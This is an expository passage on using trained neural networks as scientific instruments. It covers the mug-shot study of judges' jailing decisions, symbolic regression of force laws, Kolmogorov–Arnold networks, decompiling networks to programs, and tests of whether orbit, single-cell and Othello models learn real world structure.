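Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020, including the charges, the defendants' criminal records, the judges' decisions and the mug shots. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants. The researchers trained two models to predict the judge's decision, one on the records and the other, a neural network, on only the pixels of the mug shots.

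The two models together scored 0.780 on the same scale as the Alzheimer's classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing, and the mug shots alone scored 0.625. The face supplied (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%, of the predictive signal. Its share of the explained variance was 27%, because the mug shots explained 3% of the variation in decisions and everything together explained 11%. Judges are hard to predict, so the abstract's "up to half of the predictable variation" is a small part of the total variation. The differences are still large in practice. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predicted likelihood of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

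Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network had simply rediscovered known prejudices. They had people rate the photos for skin tone and for four traits from psychological research: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two similar defendants the judge had jailed, to capture anything people might sense but couldn't put into words. These guesses were right 51.4% of the time. Age, gender, race, the ratings and the guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network explained about twice as much of the judges' decisions as the known features did.

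Researchers usually explain an image network with a map of the pixels to which its prediction is most sensitive, similar to the scores that picked out three inputs in the knot project. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that estimates age. Age shows almost everywhere in a face, so the map highlighted almost everything. Such a map also doesn't show how a feature would have to change. Someone could learn from it that a cat's whiskers matter, for example, but not whether longer whiskers make the cat look more like a dog.

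Instead, they altered the faces. They trained a generator, G, to turn lists of numbers into artificial mug shots realistic enough to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes. Starting from a random list z, they repeatedly changed it a little in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of jail, m:

z → z + η · ∇m(G(z))

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to z. Changing the pixels directly would also raise the prediction, but the picture would soon stop looking like a face. Moving through the generator's space keeps the picture realistic. The result is a pair of faces that look alike except in whatever affects the prediction. In one example, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one face and 41% for the other.

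Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited people online to interpret these pairs, because if they had done it themselves they might have seen their own ideas in them. They first tested the procedure on age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. In the test on judges' decisions, 54 people each saw fifty pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned the answer after each guess. They began at little better than chance and reached 67% after thirty pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% of them described how well-groomed the person looked.

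A separate group of 343 people then rated all of the nearly 33,000 mug shots in the training and validation data for grooming. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail, and this relationship barely changed after the researchers allowed for all the known features.

To find a second feature, the researchers had to remove the first, so they built a new training set by matching each jailed defendant with a released one who looked equally well-groomed. They then trained a new network on it and altered more faces. This time, participants described faces as wider, rounder or puffier, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release people with heavier faces.

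| Comparison of defendants | Gap in the share jailed |
|---|---|
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 points |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 points |
| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's prediction | 20.4 points |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, these gaps imply that grooming explains roughly 0.3% of the variation in decisions and heavy-facedness roughly 0.4%. The same calculation gives 3.6% for the network, close to the 3.3% that Ludwig and Mullainathan report. By this estimate, the two named features cover at most about a fifth of what the network picked up. The true share may be somewhat higher because the ratings were noisy, with different people's ratings of the same photo correlating at only 0.14.

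The evidence from outside the network is unusually good for this kind of work. The researchers set aside about 19,000 arrests and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The core findings held when they repeated the main analyses on these cases. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see such decisions in their work, had not known about either feature. In a laboratory experiment, people played the judge with criminal records and mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This supports the claim that the features affect people's decisions in general, but the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether the features affect judges' decisions.

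Judges might also be reading faces as a sign of real risk. If that were the whole explanation, defendants whose faces scored one unit higher would have to be 1.14 units more likely to be arrested again. Among released defendants, the difference was 0.61. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been arrested again, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake.

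In one respect, this case is closer to Hubinger's proposal than the others are. The network only predicts, nobody used it to decide who goes to jail, and the study produced two sentences that people can act on. But Ludwig and Mullainathan never examined the network's activations, only how its predictions change as a face changes. Their method can also find only what ordinary people can see and name. They acknowledge this and give gravity and probability as examples of new concepts it could not have produced. The method is also limited by the image generator, because any feature the generator can't draw will be missing from the pairs of faces.

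### How well outside evidence confirms each finding

The order below is a judgement about the extracted idea, which may have weaker support than the model's predictions.

| Finding | New or known | Check outside the model | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of antibiotics (Wong and colleagues) | New class | Laboratory tests on bacteria and human cells, then infected mice | Journal article |
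| Grooming and heavy faces affect jailing (Ludwig and Mullainathan) | New to practitioners | Untouched set of arrests; experiment with randomly altered photos | Journal article |
| Prophage feature in Evo 2 | Known category | Test by another team, with uneven results across genomes (*LAMBDA*) | Research papers |
| Missing protein labels (Simon and Zou) | Missing from one database, present in another | Agreement with the second database in two examples | Journal article, first a preprint |
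| Fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's (Goodfire and Prima Mente) | New for this disease, known in cancer | 25 people from a second Oxford study | Company post |
| Cell features that predict CD3 (Cooper and colleagues) | Reported as new | Antibody stain confirms the predictions, not the features | Journal article |
| Binding sites in bacterial enzymes (Simon and Zou) | Possibly new | None yet | Journal article, first a preprint |

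## Can a trained network be turned into a formula or a readable program?

The two facial features in the jailing study covered perhaps a fifth of what the network had learned from the mug shots. Physicists hope to do better, because many physical laws can be written in one line. If a network has learned such a law, the most useful thing to extract is the formula. People can then check it against new data, combine it with what they already know and use it without deploying the network, which would suit Hubinger's proposal.

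Symbolic distillation means replacing all or part of a trained network with a formula or a readable program. To get a formula, researchers usually use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

### How a search for formulas works

Johannes Kepler searched for formulas by hand. He found his third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, by looking for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations (Cranmer, 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*). Computers have done this kind of search since the 1970s, but it is hard. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and gradient descent can't choose between operators, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a division sign.

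Cranmer's program, PySR, imitates natural selection. It stores each formula as a tree, in which every operator, constant and variable is a node, so 3.2 + x has three nodes. The search starts from thousands of random three-node formulas. It repeatedly draws a few of them, usually picks the fittest, and copies it with a random change, such as a different operator or an extra term. Sometimes it swaps branches between two formulas instead. Every so often it simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. Simplifying after every change would make some formulas harder to reach. For example, x·x − x·x would be reduced to zero before another change could turn it into x·x − x·y.

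The search produces a list with the most accurate formula at each length. Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so people need a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to compare each formula with the next shorter one on the list:

score = ln(error of the shorter formula / error of this formula) / (number of extra nodes)

A formula scores well if it cuts the error by a large factor at the cost of few extra symbols.

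### Reading the forces out of a network

Symbolic regression works only with a handful of variables, but a system of many particles has dozens. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to break the problem into pieces small enough for symbolic regression.

They simulated systems of four or eight particles under various forces, including springs, electric charges and gravity-like attraction, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. A graph network treats the particles as points, with a link between every pair. Its first function takes two particles and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. Each particle adds up the messages it receives, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the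 forces between pairs add up to a net force, but the training did not require the messages to be forces.

There is still a reason to expect the messages to be forces. Suppose the network predicts correctly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the second function turns one message into the effect of one force. With several, it has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of those effects, and only a linear function does this in every case. So if a message has exactly as many numbers as a force has components, it must be the force itself, possibly rotated or stretched.

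The condition on message length matters a great deal. Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network on four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions. For each version, they measured how well the true forces explained the largest numbers in the messages (R², where 1 is a perfect match), then tried to recover the force law by symbolic regression.

| Limit on the messages | Match with the true forces (R²) | Force laws recovered |
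|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers per message) | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Only two or three numbers, one per dimension | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their total size | 0.977 to 1.000 on six, almost 0 on the two with charges | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty for differing from random noise | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted about as well as the one with the short messages. On the two-dimensional inverse-square force, for example, both had a test error of 1.6. But the unrestricted network spread the force over a hundred numbers in a way that no short formula described. A network can therefore learn to predict a force without representing it in a form people can read.

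### An inverse-square force, worked through

For an inverse-square attraction, the force on a particle points towards its neighbour and is proportional to the neighbour's mass m₂ divided by the squared distance r². The direction is (Δx/r, Δy/r), so each component of the force contains m₂Δx/r³ or m₂Δy/r³. Since a message may be a rotated force, Cranmer and colleagues expected the search to find a weighted sum of the two. These are the longer formulas it found for one number in the message, with scores calculated from the published errors:

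| Size | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy / r² | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy / r³ | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula of size 12 has the highest score in the table, ln(913.8/160.3)/(12 − 8) = 0.44, but it leaves out the Δx term. Its error is nearly nine times that of the formula of size 20, which contains the whole law and comes second with 0.42. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a particle physics paper, describes a stricter option now in PySR, which picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest. Here the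 limit would be 26.9, so only the last two formulas would qualify and PySR would pick the one of size 20.

That formula behaves as an inverse-square law should. For a neighbour of mass 1 directly above the particle, it gives (6.07 − 308)/8 = −37.7 at a distance of 2 and (6.07 − 616)/64 = −9.5 at a distance of 4, almost exactly a quarter as much. The 6.07 is spurious, since the true law has no such term.

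Finally, the researchers fit a formula to the network's second function, replace both functions with their formulas, and refit the constants to the original data, because each round of fitting adds some error. Fitting the functions separately makes the search much smaller. If each function requires a search through a billion candidates, finding both together means searching 10¹⁸ combinations, but finding them one at a time means searching only two billion candidates. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on a six-particle simulation, they got a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

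### A new formula for dark matter

All of these laws were known in advance. Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter is around a halo, compared with the average, from the masses and positions of the halos nearby. The data came from a detailed simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. The researchers allowed a hundred numbers per message, with the penalty on size, and after training only one of them still varied noticeably. The formula for that number, combined with the formula for the second function, gave the density δᵢ around halo i as

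δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = sum over the neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that cosmologists might design by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius.

Both formulas add up what lies inside a sphere. In the new one, the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight barely changes up to a certain distance, and beyond that, doubling the distance divides it by about a million. The new formula differs in adding a constant to each neighbour's mass, so that the number of neighbours counts too, and in dividing by a term that grows with the halo's own mass. Cranmer and colleagues thought these differences interesting but couldn't yet explain them. The new formula predicts well, but only within a simulation,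 and it came without a theory.

They also tested whether the formula generalises. They hid the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings and repeated the procedure on the rest, and the search found a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the graph network was more accurate than the formula, with an error of 0.0634 against 0.0811. On the hidden halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.0892. A concept extracted from a chess program carries over the program's mistakes, but a short formula is too simple to reproduce many of a network's mistakes, so the translation can remove them. This was a single test on one dataset, and the paper claims the advantage only for this problem.

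### Newton's law from the motions of the planets

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the real solar system. It used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, with the last three years kept for testing. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a model of the orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data were therefore cleaner than raw telescope readings, and the model that produced them already included gravity.

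Nobody gave the network the masses. It had one adjustable number per body, and it divided the total force on the body by that number to get the acceleration. Training adjusted these numbers along with everything else, with the Sun's fixed at 1. The researchers then ran PySR on 500 examples of the force between two bodies, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than a hundred million formulas that the search tried, the one with the best score was Newton's law:

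F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the displacement between the bodies, and G came out very close to its true value. The network's masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors have a good physical explanation. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be estimated only from the body's pull on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and their masses were among those that were hard to estimate. With the refitted masses, the formula predicted the test orbits about as well as Newton's law with the correct masses, while the network's own predictions became inaccurate after several months.

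The result depended heavily on knowledge the researchers had built in. Their network used Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass) and his third (two bodies pull on each other equally, in opposite directions). It saw only the distances and directions between bodies, so it couldn't learn a law that depends on where in space they are. Random rotations of the data trained it to treat all directions alike, and logarithms made it easier to handle forces of very different sizes. The remaining task was to discover how the force depends on two masses and a displacement. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only with such prior knowledge. A transformer trained on planetary orbits without these constraints predicted them accurately but did not learn Newton's law.

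More recent work needs somewhat less prior knowledge. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) published *SymTorch*, a general tool that records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, fits formulas to them and replaces that part with a chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training. They used a new way of pruning the messages to recover all four force laws they tried, including the one for charges, without telling the network the number of spatial dimensions.

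They also disguised the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, by randomly projecting it into many more dimensions. A network with a narrow middle found a three-dimensional description, and they then replaced the middle part with formulas. These differed from Lorenz's equations, partly because the network had learned different coordinates. The formulas still predicted much better than the network on average over 200 new trajectories, apparently because the network had overfitted the one trajectory it was trained on.

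### Networks made of readable curves

Another approach is to build a network that is close to a formula from the start. An ordinary network has adjustable weights on its connections and a fixed function, such as ReLU, in its neurons. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has an adjustable curve on each connection, and its neurons only add. The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. After the network is trained and pruned, a person can recognise shapes such as a parabola or a logarithm in the remaining curves.

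*KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced these networks in their current form, shows what this looks like. A network trained to multiply two numbers ended up with straight lines and parabolas, because 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Another trained to divide positive numbers used logarithms and an exponential. The most interesting example is the rule for adding velocities in special relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with speeds as fractions of the speed of light. The researchers expected to need five layers for it, but pruning left only two. The short version works because

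(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

For example, two objects moving at half the speed of light each have artanh 0.5 = 0.549. The sum is 1.099, and its tanh is 0.8, which matches the original rule. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and someone who had never heard of it could have found it in the curves. *KAN* also warns that this kind of compression can make a network harder to interpret, because it combines several familiar steps into one unfamiliar step. On formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the new networks were on average no more accurate than ordinary ones, and they typically took ten times as long to train.

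A re-analysis of the knot data with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network supports Davis, who doubted that the problem needed deep learning. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), this network had about 200 parameters, compared with about 300,000 in the original network. With only the three tube measurements as inputs, it predicted the signature correctly 78.2% of the time, about the same as the original network and the mathematicians' natural slope. Turning the network's learned curves into formulas gave several candidates of different lengths, and the researchers had to add assumptions to get a formula close to the natural slope.

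### Programs and decision trees

Many tasks have no ordinary formula but do have a short program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step. Their method rewrites the hidden state as a few whole numbers and tabulates how each input changes them. It then searches for a rule that reproduces the table and writes that rule in Python. For example, a network that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s could become one line of code that adds each digit to a running total and keeps the remainder after division by 2.

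The method solved 32 of 62 test tasks. The language model GPT-4, asked to write the programs, solved 30 but failed 13 that the method solved. The comparison with GPT-4, a 2023 model, matters less now than the fact that the method uses no human-written code, so the algorithms it finds can come only from the network's training.

Transformers are harder to translate because they don't carry a compact state from step to step. Researchers can translate them into RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows that, under a simplifying assumption about one component, a transformer of the GPT-2 type has an exact equivalent in a dialect of RASP. That program could be as long and obscure as the network, but for small transformers trained on algorithms and artificial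 languages, the paper's method often produced a short program that a person could read. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had to extract their scaffolding map by hand.

An older approach turns the network into a decision tree, a chain of questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above some value, that ends in an answer. In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, an algorithm that fits a tree to a trained network. Ordinary tree-building algorithms soon run out of data, because each question splits the examples into smaller groups. Trepan can generate new examples and have the network label them, so it always has enough data to choose the next question. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used a related idea in 2017 on handwritten digits. Their tree was more accurate when it learned from a network's outputs than from the data alone, but still less accurate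 than the network.

Small trees are also attractive for safety because it is easier to prove things about them. Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from networks that play simplified versions of the video game Pong and proved that one of the trees never loses, which is very hard to prove for a network. But trees work much less well when their questions are about single pixels than when they are about quantities like blood pressure or the position of a ball, and a tree that closely matches a complicated network may need thousands of branches. Some researchers settle for rules that cover one part of a model's behaviour. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) mentions a team that explained its classifier with anchors, which are conditions that nearly fix the classifier's answer whatever the other inputs are.

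### Where the approach fails

Many formulas can fit the same data, and preferring the shortest is a choice that people make. In the inverse-square example, two reasonable rules gave different formulas from the same list. People can also choose how to measure length. Cranmer lets users set how much each operator adds to it, because a function that particle physicists use every day may be out of place in a formula about fluids. Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the listed formulas as candidates for further experiments.

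A formula can also be faithful to the network and wrong about the world. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do sums and fitted formulas to its answers. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, the rule chose

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

This formula is the correct product plus an erratic correction that describes the model's mistakes. The list also included the plain product, with a lower score. The longer formula is more useful for studying how the model goes wrong, but the shorter one is better for learning about multiplication. Nobody knows the true law for dark matter, so nobody can check a formula against it to see which parts are mistakes.

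The same experiment shows how a formula can fail outside the range it came from. The formula for addition contains the term 1/(x₀ − 70.16), which is small for three-digit numbers, the only inputs in the experiment, but becomes very large when x₀ is close to 70. The dark-matter formula stayed accurate beyond its range, but its good fit inside the range didn't guarantee that. Tan and colleagues propose fitting a simple formula around a single input when part of a network is too complicated for one formula. Such a formula is explicitly local, so using it as a general law would be a mistake.

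The search also needs the right variables. Posner and colleagues observe that equation discovery has succeeded mostly on single physical systems whose laws people already know, and that finding the right variables in raw data is still an open problem. For the solar system, people already had positions and the idea of mass, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for predicting from a defendant's face whether a judge will jail them.

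All of these difficulties arise in large general-purpose models. Tan and colleagues replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, with formulas. To make the search possible, they first compressed each layer's input into 32 numbers and its output into eight. Replacing one layer made the model 2.4% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.444. Replacing four made it nearly 10% faster but raised perplexity by up to 3 points. Most of the increase seems to have come from the compression. The formulas are useful for speed, but they explain little because their variables are unnamed mixtures of thousands of activations.

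Better searching may not help much with this, because much of what a language model knows is a long list. No formula gives the capitals of the world's countries or the past tenses of irregular verbs, and the shortest accurate description of them is about as long as the list itself. Short formulas are most likely for networks trained on one system that obeys a short law. Even then, the network needs a design that keeps the law in one place, as the results with unrestricted graph networks showed.

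## When does the inside of a model describe the world, and not only the model?

A formula or feature taken from a network teaches people about a subject only if the network has learned something true about it. Olah's claim that understanding a model must imply understanding its data rests on this assumption. But his claim is about data, and people who use a microscope want to understand the world that produced the data. The assumption can fail if the network predicts its data by rules that have little to do with how the data came about, or if it represents the data faithfully but the data don't show what causes what.

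Posner and colleagues recall an old example from the philosophy of science that illustrates the second failure. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are correct, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse. A network trained on heights and shadows could learn both calculations, but its data would not show which one is the explanation.

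### Predicting orbits without gravity

Lemos and colleagues extracted Newton's law of gravity from a network after building much of Newton's mechanics into it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns without that help. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error when predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

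Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using geometric patterns such as the ellipse. Newton's laws explained those patterns and let people answer questions that they could not answer with Kepler's. To find out whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalises. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on the state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer's knowledge is organised around the state, it should learn new tasks that depend on the state from only a few examples.

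The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read the activations. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a linear function of the state. The function was different in every dataset. They gave a separate copy of the transformer extra training on each one, and then compared the copies' answers for pairs of new points, x and x′:

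I(x, x′) = −(average over the datasets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

Here m_D is the copy trained on dataset D. If two points have nearly the same state, every linear function gives them nearly the same value. Every copy of a model that relied on the state would therefore give both points nearly the same answer, and I would be close to 0. For comparison, the researchers used an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. Unlike the oracle's answers, the transformer's were often similar for orbits with very different states and different for orbits with nearly the same state.

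In another test, the researchers trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. They searched with PySR for a formula that fitted its predictions, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
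| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

No formula contains all three quantities, and three of the five leave out the distance. The search was not at fault, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers ran it on the predictions of a simple method that looks up the two examples with the most similar true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a set of rules of thumb for particular cases instead of one law.

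The researchers gave the transformer two true force values from each test system, which is enough to fix the product of the masses and leave only the distance to work out. Without those values, the test would require something the orbits don't reveal. In the simulation, planets don't pull on one another and the sun barely moves, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

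A better objection is that the method shows only what the transformer does after more training. Its activations could still contain distances or velocities in a form that the extra training didn't use. The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, which were mostly poor at filling in missing force values. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and newer models may do better.

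### Genes that are active together

Single-cell models, such as the transformers scGPT and Geneformer, learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. In a transformer, attention sets how much the representation of one item draws on each of the others, and biologists have treated strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. The two genes may instead only be co-expressed, meaning they tend to be active in the same cells, perhaps because a third gene switches both on.

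Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared these explanations using experiments on K562, a line of cancer cells, in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 at picking out the genes that changed, and plain correlation scored 0.703. A much cruder predictor, which used only how much each gene's activity varies from cell to cell and ignored which gene had been turned down, scored 0.881. This presumably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Combining three such facts about each gene gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered that score by 0.0004.

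Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched a database of known regulatory links, then switched off the top 50. The score went from 0.704 to 0.701, a change small enough to be chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, so the heads that best matched the known links mattered less to the score than random ones.

In a second cell type, from the retina, attention did beat correlation, 0.747 to 0.658. But variability alone scored 0.866, and adding attention to the three simple facts again did not improve the score.

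Attention patterns in early layers partly match known interactions between proteins, and those in late layers partly match the database of regulatory links. Kendiukhov suggests that training rewards a model for capturing co-expression, not causes. If so, Olah's claim holds for these models, since their insides do describe the data, and the failure lies in inferring facts about the world from that data. However, the study tested only attention and a few other components, and knowledge of regulation could be stored elsewhere. Kendiukhov also had no known case of regulation to confirm that his tests would detect it.

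If such knowledge were anywhere in these models, they should be good at predicting new experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, checked this for five single-cell models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep-learning models. Biologists had switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline, working with logarithms of gene activity, just adds the two separate effects:

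activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

Every model had a much larger error than this sum. On single genes that were not in the training data, none consistently beat a prediction that was the same for every gene. Some of the models were not designed for these tasks, and all four datasets came from cancer cells. But other teams have reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperforms the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, is more cautious because the models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks.

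In the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a simple linear model that had first learned from gene-disturbing experiments on another type of cell consistently performed best. Learning from millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little more than starting from random numbers. A few thousand experiments may therefore reveal more about causes than a huge collection of observations.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

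Some networks mirror the world that produced their data. The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, written as lists of moves such as "C5". The moves were random but legal, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

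They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In one layer, a small nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

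Linear probes, which are simpler, were wrong about at least 20% of the squares on the Othello board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that they work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. The model did represent the board, but not in the terms that the first researchers had looked for. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board, and similar board features in all seven.

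Vafa and colleagues dispute what this shows. They applied their inductive bias probe to Othello models, training them on answers that depended on the board. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relied on the board would treat them alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating such orders alike, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843), and it was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another type of network to write out the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. They conclude that such networks often recover only as much of the board as they need to find the legal moves.

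However, the same paper also contains some evidence that predicting Othello moves taught a transformer something useful about the board. In a separate test, models learned to answer questions such as which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello got 95.6% right, and the untrained one got 75.4%.

The two sets of results are compatible. Probes show that the board is in the activations, and the inductive bias probe shows that the network doesn't reliably build on it when learning something new from 100 examples. A network may learn only as much about the world as its predictions require, which would explain both the Othello and the orbit results, though nobody has tested this across the two. To find the legal moves in Othello, a network needs to know where nearly all the discs are, but it can continue an orbit from past positions without any notion of force. If so, someone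 training a model as a microscope should choose a prediction task that can't be done well without the quantity they want to learn about.

### Can people extract an explanation after training?

Posner and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the orbit and single-cell studies. They argue that networks trained only to predict often contain no real mechanisms to find, because training rewards accurate predictions regardless of how a network organises what it learns. They see this, rather than the difficulty of reading networks, as the main problem. If they are right, better interpretability tools won't help much, and developers have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

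Their proposed design is a mechanistic world model. It would learn three things together: variables that describe a system, a library of mechanisms, and links that specify which variables each mechanism acts on in a particular system. A mechanism is a rule with typed slots. For example, a rule for gravity could have slots for two masses and a distance, and the same rule would serve every solar system in the simulation by Vafa and colleagues. Training would minimise a sum of three terms:

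complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for not reusing mechanisms + prediction error over all systems

A model with a separate rule of thumb for each sample of solar systems would incur a penalty for every extra rule, while one with Newton's law would incur only one penalty. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system does all of this and that the partial versions are hard to scale. They also concede that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without being designed for them.

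The best evidence for their view is probably Cranmer and colleagues' study of particle forces. The search recovered force laws only from networks with limits on their messages. The data were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers designed the networks.

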